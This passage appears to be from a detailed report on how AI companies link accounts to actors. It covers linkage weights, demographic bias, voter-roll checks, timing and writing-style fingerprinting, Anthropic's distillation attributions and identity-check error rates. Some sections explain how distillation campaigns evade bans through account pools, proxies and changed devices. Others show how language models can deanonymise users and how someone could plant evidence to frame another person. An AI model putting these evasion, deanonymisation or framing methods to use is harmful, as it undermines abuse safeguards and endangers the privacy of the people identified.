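0.7 / 0.02 = 35, not 0.7 / 0.002 = 350.

The program overstates the evidence tenfold for these customers, which makes the match weight 3.3 too high. With the correct u, the probability that the two accounts belong to the same actor falls from 56% to 11%.

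The error matters just as much at higher scores. The ban threshold in the earlier example required odds of 20 to 1, at which about one ban in 21 is a mistake. For someone with this surname, the true odds at that threshold are 2 to 1, so one ban in three is a mistake.

The company would not notice the problem from the average u of 0.002, because a surname that 2% of customers have contributes only 0.02² = 0.0004 to it.

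Giving each surname a weight based on its frequency, as Fellegi and Sunter proposed, corrects this error but can leave another. Suppose 2% of all customers have the surname, but 20% of customers in one district do. Two accounts that share a local internet address probably both come from that district, so the surname would agree by chance one time in five. Even the corrected evidence ratio of 35 is then ten times too high, because it should be 3.5. The error arises because surname and internet address are not independent, as with relatives in one household, but here it affects a whole community.

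### What the studies found

Bohensky's review covers 33 studies that compared the people whose records linked with those whose records did not.

| Characteristic | Studies | No difference | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group | 14 | 5 | 7 found lower linkage for minorities, 1 found the reverse, 1 depended on the method |
| Income or social class | 11 | 2 | 9 found lower linkage for poorer or less educated people |
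| Sex | 10 | 5 | 3 found lower linkage for men, 2 for women |
| Age | 18 | 5 | Lower for the young in some, for the old in others |
| Hospital or area | 14 | 1 | 13 found differences between sites |

The reversed result came from Australia, where locally born mothers more often gave birth in private hospitals, which did not supply mothers' full names. Differences between sites were the most consistent finding. In Ontario, for example, about 22% of psychiatric patients at community agencies had a wrong identifying code, compared with 0.5% at psychiatric hospitals, possibly because the agencies had less experienced data-entry staff.

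These studies compare linked with unlinked records, which is weak evidence about the accuracy of linkage. A record may be unlinked because it has no counterpart in the other file or because its subject refused consent. Bohensky and colleagues attribute the income differences mainly to consent and incomplete data. The effect of consent wouldn't apply to a company that links accounts without asking. The comparison also doesn't measure false matches.

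Randall and colleagues avoided both problems by looking for duplicates in four Australian hospital files for which specialist linkage units had already established the true matches. The files held 31.8 million records in all. Precision and recall were each about one percentage point lower for people born since 1980 than for those born before 1950, and this held in all four files. Recall was also lower for people in remote areas in three of the files. The gap was largest in Western Australia's hospital admissions, where the program missed 10.4% of matches in remote areas and 3.7% in major cities. Of the links it made there, 5.6% were false in remote areas and 0.2% in cities.

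Remoteness may not be the direct cause of less accurate linkage. Indigenous Australians make up 28% of people in remote areas and 1% in major cities, and earlier studies had found that their records link less well. Randall's group also counted a pair as remote if either record had a remote address, so the remote figures include people who had moved.

Poorer people were linked less accurately in Western Australia's hospital file, but in the New South Wales hospital file richer people were, probably because private hospitals there supplied no names. A group's disadvantage in one file is therefore weak evidence that it will be disadvantaged in another.

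The intensive care data, which come from units in England, Scotland and Wales, show large differences by ethnic group. After adjusting for age, deprivation and hospital, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found that, compared with White patients, Black patients had 3.6 times the odds of a missed match and 4.1 times the odds of a false match. The second figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 9.4) because only 11 Black patients had a false match. Moving the match threshold could not have fixed the problem, because it would have reduced one error and increased the other.

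*Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources* (Harron, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues, 2017) compared 30,000 English hospital records with the health service's central register. Asian patients had slightly fewer errors in their identifying details than White patients, whereas in intensive care they had more missed matches. Errors in identifying details are not the same as errors in links, but the contrast is another reason not to treat any group as hard to link everywhere.

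### The Indiana study

The largest recent test used 62,000 pairs of records from Indiana, drawn from a statewide health network, newborn screening, a county health department and a federal list of deaths. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared the decisions of a Fellegi–Sunter program with those of two reviewers. The reviewers agreed on 96.1% of pairs, and a third reviewer decided the rest.

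The study's results by race are inconsistent. Its abstract gives a range for recall of 0.85 to 0.99, and its main text gives 0.58 to 0.99. The lowest F1 score by race, combining precision and recall, is 0.85 in both. A group with a recall of 0.58 could not score that high, because even with perfect precision its F1 would be

2 × 1 × 0.58 / (1 + 0.58) = 0.73.

The abstract's figure is more likely to be right because it fits the other results. The 0.58 could be a misprint, or come from a very small group missing from the other ranges, such as the 30 pairs of Native American patients in the health network data.

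The clearer finding is that accuracy depended more on the file than on the group. Recall and F1 were lower in the newborn and death files than in the other two for both sexes. Linkage was less accurate in newborn screening than in the health network for Asian, Black and White patients alike. Within newborn screening, accuracy was fairly similar across races. Newborns' records are often less complete, and many babies don't yet have a first name.

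The study's design probably makes the groups look more alike than they are. A pair counted towards a racial group only if both records gave the same race, but 28% of the health network's records in the sample lacked race and 48% lacked ethnicity. Barboi and colleagues report that results varied most among pairs with missing or conflicting details, which these comparisons exclude. They also ran the program separately within each group, whereas a company would normally run it once for everyone. They warn that reviewers may misjudge unfamiliar names, in which case some of the program's errors would count as correct.

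### People who receive no linkage key

The US Census Bureau links files using an identifier called a linkage key, but it cannot assign one to everyone. When Limburg and colleagues tested the bureau's system on 200,000 patients of a health system in the southeastern United States, 94% received a key. They then estimated how likely different kinds of patient were to receive one. The examples below are all men born in 1985 or later who lived in the state.

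| Race and ethnicity | Language | Insurance | Chance of a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | English | Private | 99.6% |
| White, Hispanic | English | Private | 98.9% |
| Other race, Hispanic | English | Private | 97.3% |
| Other race, Hispanic | Spanish | Private | 86.6% |
| Other race, Hispanic | Spanish | None | 35.3% |

Race and ethnicity alone made little difference for insured English speakers. The large drops came with needing an interpreter and with being uninsured. The last figure may be too low, since the study's odds ratio for private insurance implies about 49%, but both values are far below the other figures.

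Luque, Bond and colleagues (2014), in *The Nature of the Bias When Studying Only Linkable Person Records*, found similar patterns in the bureau's main household survey. Recent movers, renters, noncitizens, people with poor English and people without insurance were less likely to get a key. Some of them may have had no record in the government's reference files, and better scoring cannot help in such cases.

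*Non-Random Assignment of Individual Identifiers and Selection into Linked Data* (2026) reports that researchers overestimate average earnings when they include only people who have linkage keys.

### When a missed match accuses someone

In a search for banned users, a false match implicates an innocent customer and a missed match lets an offender return. The effects of the two errors are reversed when people must match a list to show that they are entitled to something, because a missed match then makes an honest person look like an impostor. A search for banned users may therefore miss someone whose name has several spellings, while an entitlement check may wrongly reject them.

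The US government's citizenship checks on voters are an example of the second kind. The Department of Homeland Security runs a tool called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which it expanded in 2025 so that states could check whole voter rolls. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that SAVE repeatedly misidentified citizens as noncitizens, especially those born abroad.

SAVE first looks up the voter's citizenship in Social Security data. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, so the tool can find the right person and still get an outdated answer. It then searches other databases for a newer record. The department's own files hold some of the most accurate information, but searching them requires an immigration identifier that the tool can't always find. Most citizens born in the United States don't depend on this second search,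 but a naturalised citizen with an outdated Social Security record can look like a noncitizen if it fails.

Missouri told local officials to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the results. St. Louis County's list had 691 names. After the department added passport data and the state revised its lists, 133 remained, a drop of about 81%.

Texas checked more than 18 million voters and flagged 2,724 as possible noncitizens. In the 97 counties that gave reporters data, more than 5% of those flagged proved to be citizens. This is a minimum, because many people never answered the letters asking for proof. In Denton County, officials established the status of only 26 of 84 flagged voters, and 12 of those were citizens. The error rate among all 84 could be from 14%, if none of the other 58 were citizens, to 83%, if all of them were. The county removed people who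 did not reply in time.

Such errors fall mostly on naturalised citizens and other citizens born abroad, whose risk is much higher than the low overall rate suggests. According to PolitiFact, SAVE had processed more than 59 million voter queries, and officials had referred about 10,000 people for further investigation. Even if half of those people were citizens, officials would have wrongly referred fewer than one voter in 10,000.

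Some citizens have no citizenship record for any program to find. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the most common errors involve people such as those born abroad to American parents who never obtained an official record of their citizenship. For others, a second source would have confirmed their citizenship. Travis County learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the state's driver-licence agency. The Texas Tribune reports that Texas did not request a statewide check of that agency's records until May 2026, about six months after it announced the flags.

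### Customers who share a carrier's internet addresses

AI companies face a similar problem with internet addresses. Many mobile carriers have far fewer addresses than customers, so they put hundreds or thousands of people behind each one. *One IP address, many users* (2025), by the website security company Cloudflare, found that these shared addresses hit rate limits (caps on requests from one address) about three times as often as other addresses. This mainly affects developing regions, where carriers tend to have fewer addresses per customer.

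For linkage, such an address has a much higher u-probability than a home connection. Suppose 5% of an AI company's customers use one carrier, which has 2,000 addresses, and each customer passes through 20 of them at random in a week. The chance that two of the carrier's customers have at least one address in common is

1 − (1 − 20/2,000)²⁰ = 18%.

Since they make up 5% of all customers, each of them shares an address with about 0.9% of the company's accounts in a week. This is 18 times the average u of 0.05% used in the earlier example. Using the correct u for these people would reduce from 56% to 6.5% the probability that the two accounts in that example have the same actor.

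Ignoring widely shared addresses would avoid these false matches and the accusations they cause, but it would also miss some real links between accounts on the same carrier, making it easier for banned users there to return.

### Which remedies work

Harron and colleagues tested group-specific weights in a simulation. They calculated separate m- and u-probabilities for 36 combinations of age, sex and ethnic group, and set the threshold so that the program linked no more than 1% of non-matching pairs. Recall rose from 79% to 97%, and the estimated share of patients readmitted to hospital rose from 7.4% to 8.7%, close to the true 8.8%. Weights that allowed for dependence between fields, but not for differences between groups, brought no improvement.

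The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the weights and the simulated records came from the same data. Postcodes were missing for 83% of infants, and the program counted blanks as disagreements. Giving blanks a weight of zero might have produced some of the gain without separate groups.

An AI company seldom knows its customers' ethnic groups, and guessing them from names would add errors, but it may not need this information. In the same simulation, hospital-specific weights corrected the readmission rate about as well as weights based on personal characteristics. A company could similarly use separate weights for each carrier or country, along with the frequency of each surname.

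Even with correct weights, results can differ between groups. Under the bell curves used earlier, the company finds about 43% of returning users at the ban threshold. If a common surname lowers every true match's score by 3.3, the company finds only about 30% of the returning users who have that surname, although it accuses people with the surname no more readily than the evidence justifies.

Closing that gap requires better evidence. Between 2009 and 2010, the Census Bureau added taxpayer numbers issued to people without Social Security numbers, as well as more searches, such as one of past residents of the same address. Luque and colleagues report that the share of survey records with a key rose from 88.1% to 92.6%, and that the differences between most groups shrank. The comparison uses two different years of the survey, but the changes targeted people the old system missed, so they probably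 explain much of the improvement. In Missouri, too, new data removed many citizens from the lists.

Separate thresholds for each group look less useful. When Randall and colleagues chose the best threshold for each group, precision and recall hardly changed. Most pairs in their files scored well above or well below any sensible threshold. Separate thresholds might matter more in a search for banned users, where many pairs are doubtful, but they are crude. Raising the threshold by 3.3 for everyone in a group with common surnames would correct the pairs whose surnames agree but wrongly penalise the rest. If the probabilities are right for each group and each type of error does the same harm across groups, the probability needed for a ban should also be the same.

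Researchers can also give more weight to linked people who resemble those they could not link. This can increase error if they know too little about who is missing. In slides on an earlier stage of the Census Bureau's earnings research, Raze, Perales and Landivar (2024) show that adjusting only for age, sex and ethnicity increased the error in Hispanic workers' average wages. Reweighting also corrects only averages, so it does not help a person who has lost an account or a vote.

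Reporting errors by group would show whether any remedy was working, but small numbers make this difficult. At the ban threshold in the invented case, the program makes about five false links. For a group with 5% of the customers, the expected number is 0.25 if its risk is average and one if its risk is four times as high. It would not be surprising to find no false links in the group in either case.

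A better test is to compare customers who are known to be different people, because even a modest number of customers form a great many pairs. If a company had verified the identities of 100,000 customers in one country, it could compare about five billion pairs. A false match rate of one in a billion would produce about five false links, and a rate ten times higher would produce about fifty. Missed matches are harder to measure this way, because the company would need customers who openly hold two accounts, and they may not resemble people who hide a second account.

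Any report of linkage accuracy by group should include people whose group is unknown. Of the 115 intensive care patients with a false match, 50 (43%) had no ethnic group on record, so a table limited to known groups would have omitted them.

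## How AI companies link accounts to actors

The worked examples so far have used a device, an internet address, a surname and a payment card. An AI company can also compare phone numbers, email addresses, and the timing, content and writing style of requests. Two accounts can match on any of these because one actor holds both, or because two different actors have something in common.

| Signal | Why it agrees for one actor | Why it agrees for different actors | Cost of changing it |
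|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Same home, office or server | Shared household, campus, mobile carrier or proxy service | Very low |
| Device fingerprint | Same computer and browser | Shared computer, or identical office laptops | Low to moderate |
| Payment | Same card or bank account | Family card, company card, reseller or stolen card | Low to moderate |
| Phone number | People keep a number for years | Shared line, or a number that has passed to a new owner | Low |
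| Email | Same domain or naming habit | Same employer or popular email provider | Almost nothing |
| Timing | Same program or working hours | Same time zone or similar software | Low for software, higher for personal habits |
| Request content | Same project or files | Colleagues, classmates or copied prompts | High, because the work itself has to change |
| Writing style | Lasting habits of wording | Short prompts, or text that an AI wrote | Moderate |

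The details that a company collects at sign-up are among the easiest to change. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts hidden behind home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Two accounts seldom have the same email address anyway, because a company usually allows only one account per address. The company therefore has to compare domains and naming habits, which many strangers share.

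No published study seems to measure how accurately payment, phone or email details link AI accounts. For devices, the nearest figure is the 75% identification rate that Rocher and colleagues forecast for browser fingerprints. That rate reflects only how rarely two devices look alike, which determines the u-probability. The m-probability depends on how long a fingerprint stays the same before, for example, a browser update or a new laptop changes it.

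### Timing

People who run many accounts usually let a program decide which account sends each request. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, shows that such a program leaves a pattern in the times when requests start and finish. Suppose eight copies of a program, each sending one request at a time, share 40 accounts. At most eight accounts are ever busy, and the total stays steady because a copy that finishes on one account soon starts on another. Khilar compares how much the total number of requests in progress varies with how much each account varies by itself:

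R = variance of the total / sum of the accounts' variances.

Unrelated accounts give an R of 1. If each copy is busy for a share *p* of the time and picks at random among *M* accounts,

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M).

With *p* at 0.75 and 40 accounts, R is about 0.25.

Khilar tested the method on three hours of logs from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models, after adding simulated pools of accounts. Given a fifth of a pool's accounts, the method ranked all other accounts by how likely they were to belong to that pool. For four kinds of pool, a member outranked an outsider 94% to 100% of the time. Even at 95%, an average member ranks below about 150 of 3,000 outsiders. In tests on a small live system, Khilar took as many top-ranked accounts as each pool contained. Between 29% and 100% of these belonged to the pool, depending on how the pool chose which account to use.

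The Chutes logs also contained real groups. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. If requests had reached those accounts at random, the counts would probably have ranged from about 155 to 220, so one program almost certainly distributed requests among all 46. Khilar cannot tell from the logs who ran it, and sharing accounts in this way may be legitimate on that service.

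An honest company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same timing pattern as a distillation campaign, which uses one AI model's answers to train another. If honest groups of accounts outnumber campaigns ten to one, only about 9% of the groups found by timing alone will be campaigns. Khilar therefore recommends starting from accounts that other evidence has already implicated. Investigators can then use timing to find accounts that were bought or stolen separately and share no card, address or device.

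### Request content and writing style

Someone who returns after a ban and wants help with the same project has to describe it again. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), Pham, Sheils and colleagues tested whether prompts alone can identify people. They converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for the most similar conversation from a known user. They set the similarity threshold so that they wrongly matched at most 10% of the people who were not among the known users. At that threshold, they correctly identified 50–75% of about 30 coding assistant users from at least one conversation, and up to about 10% of some 500 to 1,500 chatbot users. Accuracy tended to fall as the time between conversations grew.

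A company could not search its whole customer base this way, because if it had 500 million live accounts, a 10% false match rate would wrongly flag 50 million of them. The labels in the chatbot data are also imperfect. Pham and colleagues assumed that conversations with the same internet address, browser and language setting came from one person, so two students on one campus could be counted as one person.

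It is unclear whether topic or wording is more useful for identifying users. When Pham and colleagues used software to rewrite prompts in a uniform style or to remove names, the share of users they identified hardly changed. That suggests topic matters more, so two colleagues on one project might look like one person. But in *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) studied 20,680 prompts from 1,034 users and found that word choice identified people better than meaning did. They also found that users differ a lot from one another but write inconsistently across contexts. In linkage terms, both u and m are low, so a close match in style is strong evidence for a link, while a poor match is only weak evidence against one.

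Longer texts reveal more about who wrote them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The models summarised each person's posts, searched for similar profiles, compared the best candidates and gave each match a confidence score. They correctly matched 45.1% of 987 people among about 89,000 candidates, at 99% precision (99% of the matches they made were correct). An older method that compared lists of attributes matched 0.1%. A separate test of how the number of candidates affects the results gave 33.0% at the same precision and number of candidates, so the exact figure is uncertain.

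The number of candidates had a fairly small effect. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% among 1,000 candidates to 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to 27% among 100 million, but that is more than a thousand times as many candidates as they tested.

In these tests, everyone the models searched for had an account among the candidates, whereas most banned users never return. At 99% precision, the models matched about 0.5% of the people they searched for to the wrong account. If the same rate applied to 10,000 banned users, of whom 2,000 had come back, the models would find about 900 of those 2,000 and make about 46 false matches, a precision of 95%.

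A test on Reddit is closer to the case of a returning user. Lermen and colleagues split each person's comments into two profiles, separated by a year, and tried to match them. At 99% precision, they matched about a third of 5,000 people among 10,000 candidates. Those people had written hundreds of comments and weren't trying to hide, while the median chatbot conversation in the data of Pham and colleagues contains 45 words from the user. Recall depends heavily on the amount of text. In another test, on film discussions, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

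Language models can also name the person behind an account. Lermen and colleagues removed the names and direct identifiers from 338 Hacker News profiles and gave summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. The profiles' owners had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they are probably easier to identify than most people. The agent also named 9 of 33 scientists from anonymised interviews about their use of AI, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand. There is less evidence for chatbot logs. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes an agent that correctly named one person from the anonymised ChatGPT logs of a group of at most 12 people. This shows that such identification is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

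### The accounts that Anthropic tied to AI laboratories

The largest disclosed attributions of AI accounts concern distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

The evidence for common control is clearest for DeepSeek, whose accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic relies mainly on request metadata. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. If senior staff took part, that also supports the claim that Moonshot directed the work. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and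 technical infrastructure, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, but does not disclose how many of the 24,000 accounts had metadata that pointed to a named person. If only a few hundred did, the other accounts are tied to the campaigns only through their links to those few hundred. The evidence that a laboratory took part can therefore be much stronger than the evidence about any single account.

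Anthropic's figures for Alibaba show how much such counts can change. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so the extra 122 million would have taken at least six weeks. Later traffic could explain the increase if it stayed near that peak. Otherwise, Anthropic must also have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

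### When one account carries several actors' requests

A proxy service can control an account while others direct its use. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The evidence that one party controlled those accounts may be sound, but that party is the proxy service. Unless Anthropic attributed each request separately, its total for Alibaba could include some of DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's exchanges.

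A smaller case involved a reseller whose single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. A system that aggregated conduct by account would have attributed all the other customers' requests to this person. Banning the account would have cut off every customer, including any who had done nothing of concern.

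According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, so volume alone would not have made the accounts look unusual. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person and believed the requests were going to Kimi, Moonshot's own model. An investigator who relied on the requests' content might have concluded that the Chinese military had opened an account to get around Anthropic's restrictions, when it was Moonshot that had sent the requests to Claude.

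Writing style is weaker evidence of who controls an account when the account sends other people's words. Anthropic reports that Xiaomi saved users' conversations with Xiaomi's models and replayed them to Claude, in more than 400,000 requests through over 1,500 accounts. Those requests contained the words of hundreds of people who had never used the accounts. A program that links accounts by style could mistakenly connect one of these people's own accounts to Xiaomi's campaign.

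Stolen credentials cause a different error. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's key for an AI service, then used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The account's name, email address and payment details would all have identified the company, so a program that relied on those fields would have linked the attacks to it with high confidence. Only signals that change with the user, such as the internet address, the working hours and the content of requests, could have revealed the thieves.

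SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company. A laboratory that buys transcripts doesn't need an account to get them, so linking accounts would not identify it.

Clustering conversations by author could help separate people who share an account, but it is still inaccurate. Pham and colleagues measured what share of each conversation's group had the same author, and what share of that author's conversations the group contained. They averaged each measure and combined the two averages into one score. The scores were about 0.45 to 0.6 for coding and 0.4 to 0.5 for chat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random groups.

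### Replies and outside evidence

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report that the commerce ministry called such claims by US agencies groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere. After Anthropic's September report, the foreign ministry said it opposed distortion of the facts and smears against China, according to the Hong Kong outlet Now Finance (2026). Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who argues that distillation is common in the industry and that Anthropic wants to protect a monopoly. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment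 when the article appeared.

These replies mostly dispute whether distillation is wrong. They don't address the evidence that particular accounts belonged to particular companies, and outsiders can't test that evidence because the logs are private. Anthropic also has an interest here, since it argues that the attacks strengthen the case for chip export controls. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, who noted that the February disclosure coincided with the debate over those exports. Anthropic's interest is a reason to want outside confirmation, but it doesn't make the links less likely to be correct.

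As partial confirmation, Anthropic says that industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms in some of the February cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract the reasoning of Google's Gemini model, and attributes such attacks to companies and researchers around the world. The report supports the claim that distillation happens on a large scale, but not that a given laboratory did it. Now Finance reports that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI have also accused Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale distillation.

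These sources add more if they had their own evidence. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. If a partner used those indicators to recognise an actor, its agreement partly repeats Anthropic's finding, much as a shared surname adds little once two relatives already share an address.

### The second Tumbler Ridge account

The best-documented missed match is the second ChatGPT account of the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI found it only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police announced the shooter's name, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CP24. OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

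O'Leary does not explain in the letter to the Canadian government how the name led to the account, or why OpenAI's system for detecting returning users had missed it. The two accounts may have shared too few details for the system to compare them, or it may have compared them and given them a score below its threshold. Better blocking might help in the first case, and a lower threshold might help in the second. O'Leary promises stronger detection and more attention to the highest-risk offenders, which would amount to a lower threshold for the cases where a missed match does the most harm.

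This missed match became known only because the user committed a notorious crime and the police released a name, so it can't be used to estimate how often the system fails.

### How m and u drift when actors adapt

Users respond to bans by changing their details. When Anthropic banned the first pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

A company that estimates m from the returning users it has caught will set it too high. Suppose 1,000 banned users return, and 600 of them keep their old device. If the program catches 90% of those 600 but only 20% of the other 400, it catches 540 who kept their device and 80 who changed it. Among the 620 it caught, 87% kept their device, so the company sets m at 0.87 when the true figure is 0.60. The program then counts a new device about three times too heavily against a link. As a result, it will miss more of the users who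 change devices, and they will make up an even smaller share of the next round of data.

The u-probability also drifts. If 1% of all customers start using one proxy service and appear under the same address, a match on that address becomes about as uninformative as a match on the mobile carrier's addresses discussed earlier. A company that updates its weights once a year could make false matches for months before noticing.

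### Planted evidence

Linkage theory assumes that records of different actors agree only by coincidence or because the actors share something, such as a household. Someone who wants another person banned or investigated can create agreement on purpose by making an abusive account look like that person's.

Adding more fields does not solve this problem if the imitator has copied them too. Suppose that, among banned accounts that closely resemble a live one, one in 50 is an imitation. The probability that the two accounts have the same actor is then at most 98%. Agreement on another copied field can't raise it, because that field agrees in genuine matches and imitations alike. In the earlier example, 98% was enough for a ban, which needed 95.2%, but not for a police referral, which needed 99.9%. Only evidence that an imitator could not easily know or reproduce would raise the probability that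 far.

An impostor can most easily copy details that are public, such as a person's name, employer and published writing. The metadata that Anthropic matched to the public profiles of Moonshot's staff may have been of this kind. An impostor seems unlikely in that case, because the campaign involved 3.4 million exchanges and would have been an expensive way to frame a competitor. Framing an individual, however, might take only one account and a few requests.

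### Published error rates

No AI company seems to publish a false match rate or a recall for the links it makes between accounts. The closest figure is a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which Khilar quotes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). It applies to the classifiers that ban accounts for distillation. Investigators can still be wrong about who controls an account that was correctly identified as distilling Claude.

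If the 0.1% is a share of the ordinary accounts that the classifiers check, rather than of the banned accounts, a million ordinary accounts could produce up to 1,000 mistaken bans.

Anthropic also publishes the number of banned users who appeal and the number of bans it overturns. These counts cover bans for every reason, so readers cannot tell how many resulted from a wrong link. They also omit users who never appealed, perhaps because those users did not know that another person's conduct had led to the ban.

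## What identity checks solve and what they leave open

Anthropic and OpenAI now ask some users for a government document and a selfie, which banks call a know-your-customer (KYC) check. The check gives the company details that customers otherwise leave out or invent, such as a legal name, a date of birth and a document number. A passport is also much harder to replace than a payment card or a laptop. If two accounts pass with the same passport, the same person almost certainly took both checks.

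### How a document-and-selfie check works

The user photographs the document with a phone, and software reads the text on it. A second program tests whether the document is genuine, for example by looking for altered text or the wrong layout. The user then takes a selfie. A liveness test looks for signs that the camera is facing a living person rather than a printed photo, a mask or a screen. Active tests require an action from the user, such as turning their head, while passive ones only analyse the image. A face-matching program then compares the selfie with the photo on the document and passes the user if the similarity score is above a threshold.

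The steps stop different kinds of fraud. A forger who puts their own photo on a fake document can pass the liveness test and the face comparison, so only the document test can catch them. A thief with a stolen passport has a genuine document, so only the liveness test and the face comparison can catch them. If the passport's owner is paid to take the check and hand over the account, every step correctly passes them, but someone else then uses the account.

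Passing an identity check therefore shows that someone who resembled the photo on an apparently genuine document was at the camera at the time, but not who directs the account today.

### Error rates at each step

Checking whether a document is genuine seems to be the weakest step. The US Department of Homeland Security tried seven products on real Maryland and California documents and on forgeries. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five accepted too many forgeries and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one met the department's minimum standards for both.

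One product rejected 0.6% of genuine documents and accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Its approval multiplies the odds that a document is genuine by 99.4/13.8, or 7.2. That is a match weight of 2.8, less than the weight added by a matching month of birth in the earlier example. Another product rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of forgeries, so its approval was evidence that a document was fake.

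Face comparison did much better. Of 16 products, ten met all the minimum standards, although three rejected more than half of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The median product made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. The false match rate for similar impostors is probably more relevant, because a thief with several stolen passports will choose the one whose photo looks most like them. One vendor, Shufti, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons between demographically similar people, or one in 5,000.

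Liveness tests came in between. The department tested 18 of them. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active tests and one of the 12 passive tests caught enough attacks. That passive test missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people.

People who go through the whole process at home fail more often than the best of these results suggest. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), 3,991 volunteers photographed their own documents and faces with their own phones. All were genuine, but the five products tested rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of them. The study kept the vendors anonymous, so we can't attribute any of these rates to Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks.

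The volunteers did not learn whether they had passed, whereas a rejected Claude user can try again. If failures were independent, a second attempt would cut a 10.5% rejection rate to 1.1%. The real improvement would be smaller, because a worn card or a poor camera is likely to fail twice. Retries also help forgers. A forger with a 13.8% chance of passing each attempt has a 36% chance of passing at least once in three.

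### Differences between groups

One of the five products rejected Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones significantly more often than its average rejection rate of 15.8%. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than its average. Fatima and colleagues found two products equitable for every group, but their test could miss large differences. For one of those two, the average was 14.3% and the margin of error was 7.9 points, so a group rejected 22% of the time would still have counted as equitable.

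The US standards agency NIST, which tests face-recognition programs, explains in *FRTE Demographics* that false rejections depend heavily on photo quality. For example, poor lighting underexposes dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height distorts the faces of very tall or short people. False matches occur even with perfect photos, because the program cannot distinguish some people's faces. They can be more common in groups that were rare in the program's training data.

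False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, cites a 2022 NIST report in which the same threshold produced a false match rate of one in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over. Face comparison would give a woman in the second group little protection against a thief of similar age and origin who had stolen her passport. Programs have improved since, but slides by Grother of NIST list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

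### Finding a second account by face or document

All these rates are for comparing one selfie with one document, but searching for a returning user requires many more comparisons. In its comparison of demographic groups, NIST sets each program's overall false match rate at 0.003%. At that rate, comparing one banned user's selfie with 500 million others would produce about 15,000 false matches.

Comparing document numbers avoids that problem but misses people who use a passport for one account and a driving licence for the next. A better method would be to select accounts with the same name and date of birth, then compare the faces. In the voter data, about 97% of the pairs of records with the same name and birthday belonged to two different people, and a good face comparison would tell nearly all of them apart. Identity checks could therefore largely solve the problem of duplicates among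 verified accounts, if the documents were genuine and the company kept the data of the people it banned.

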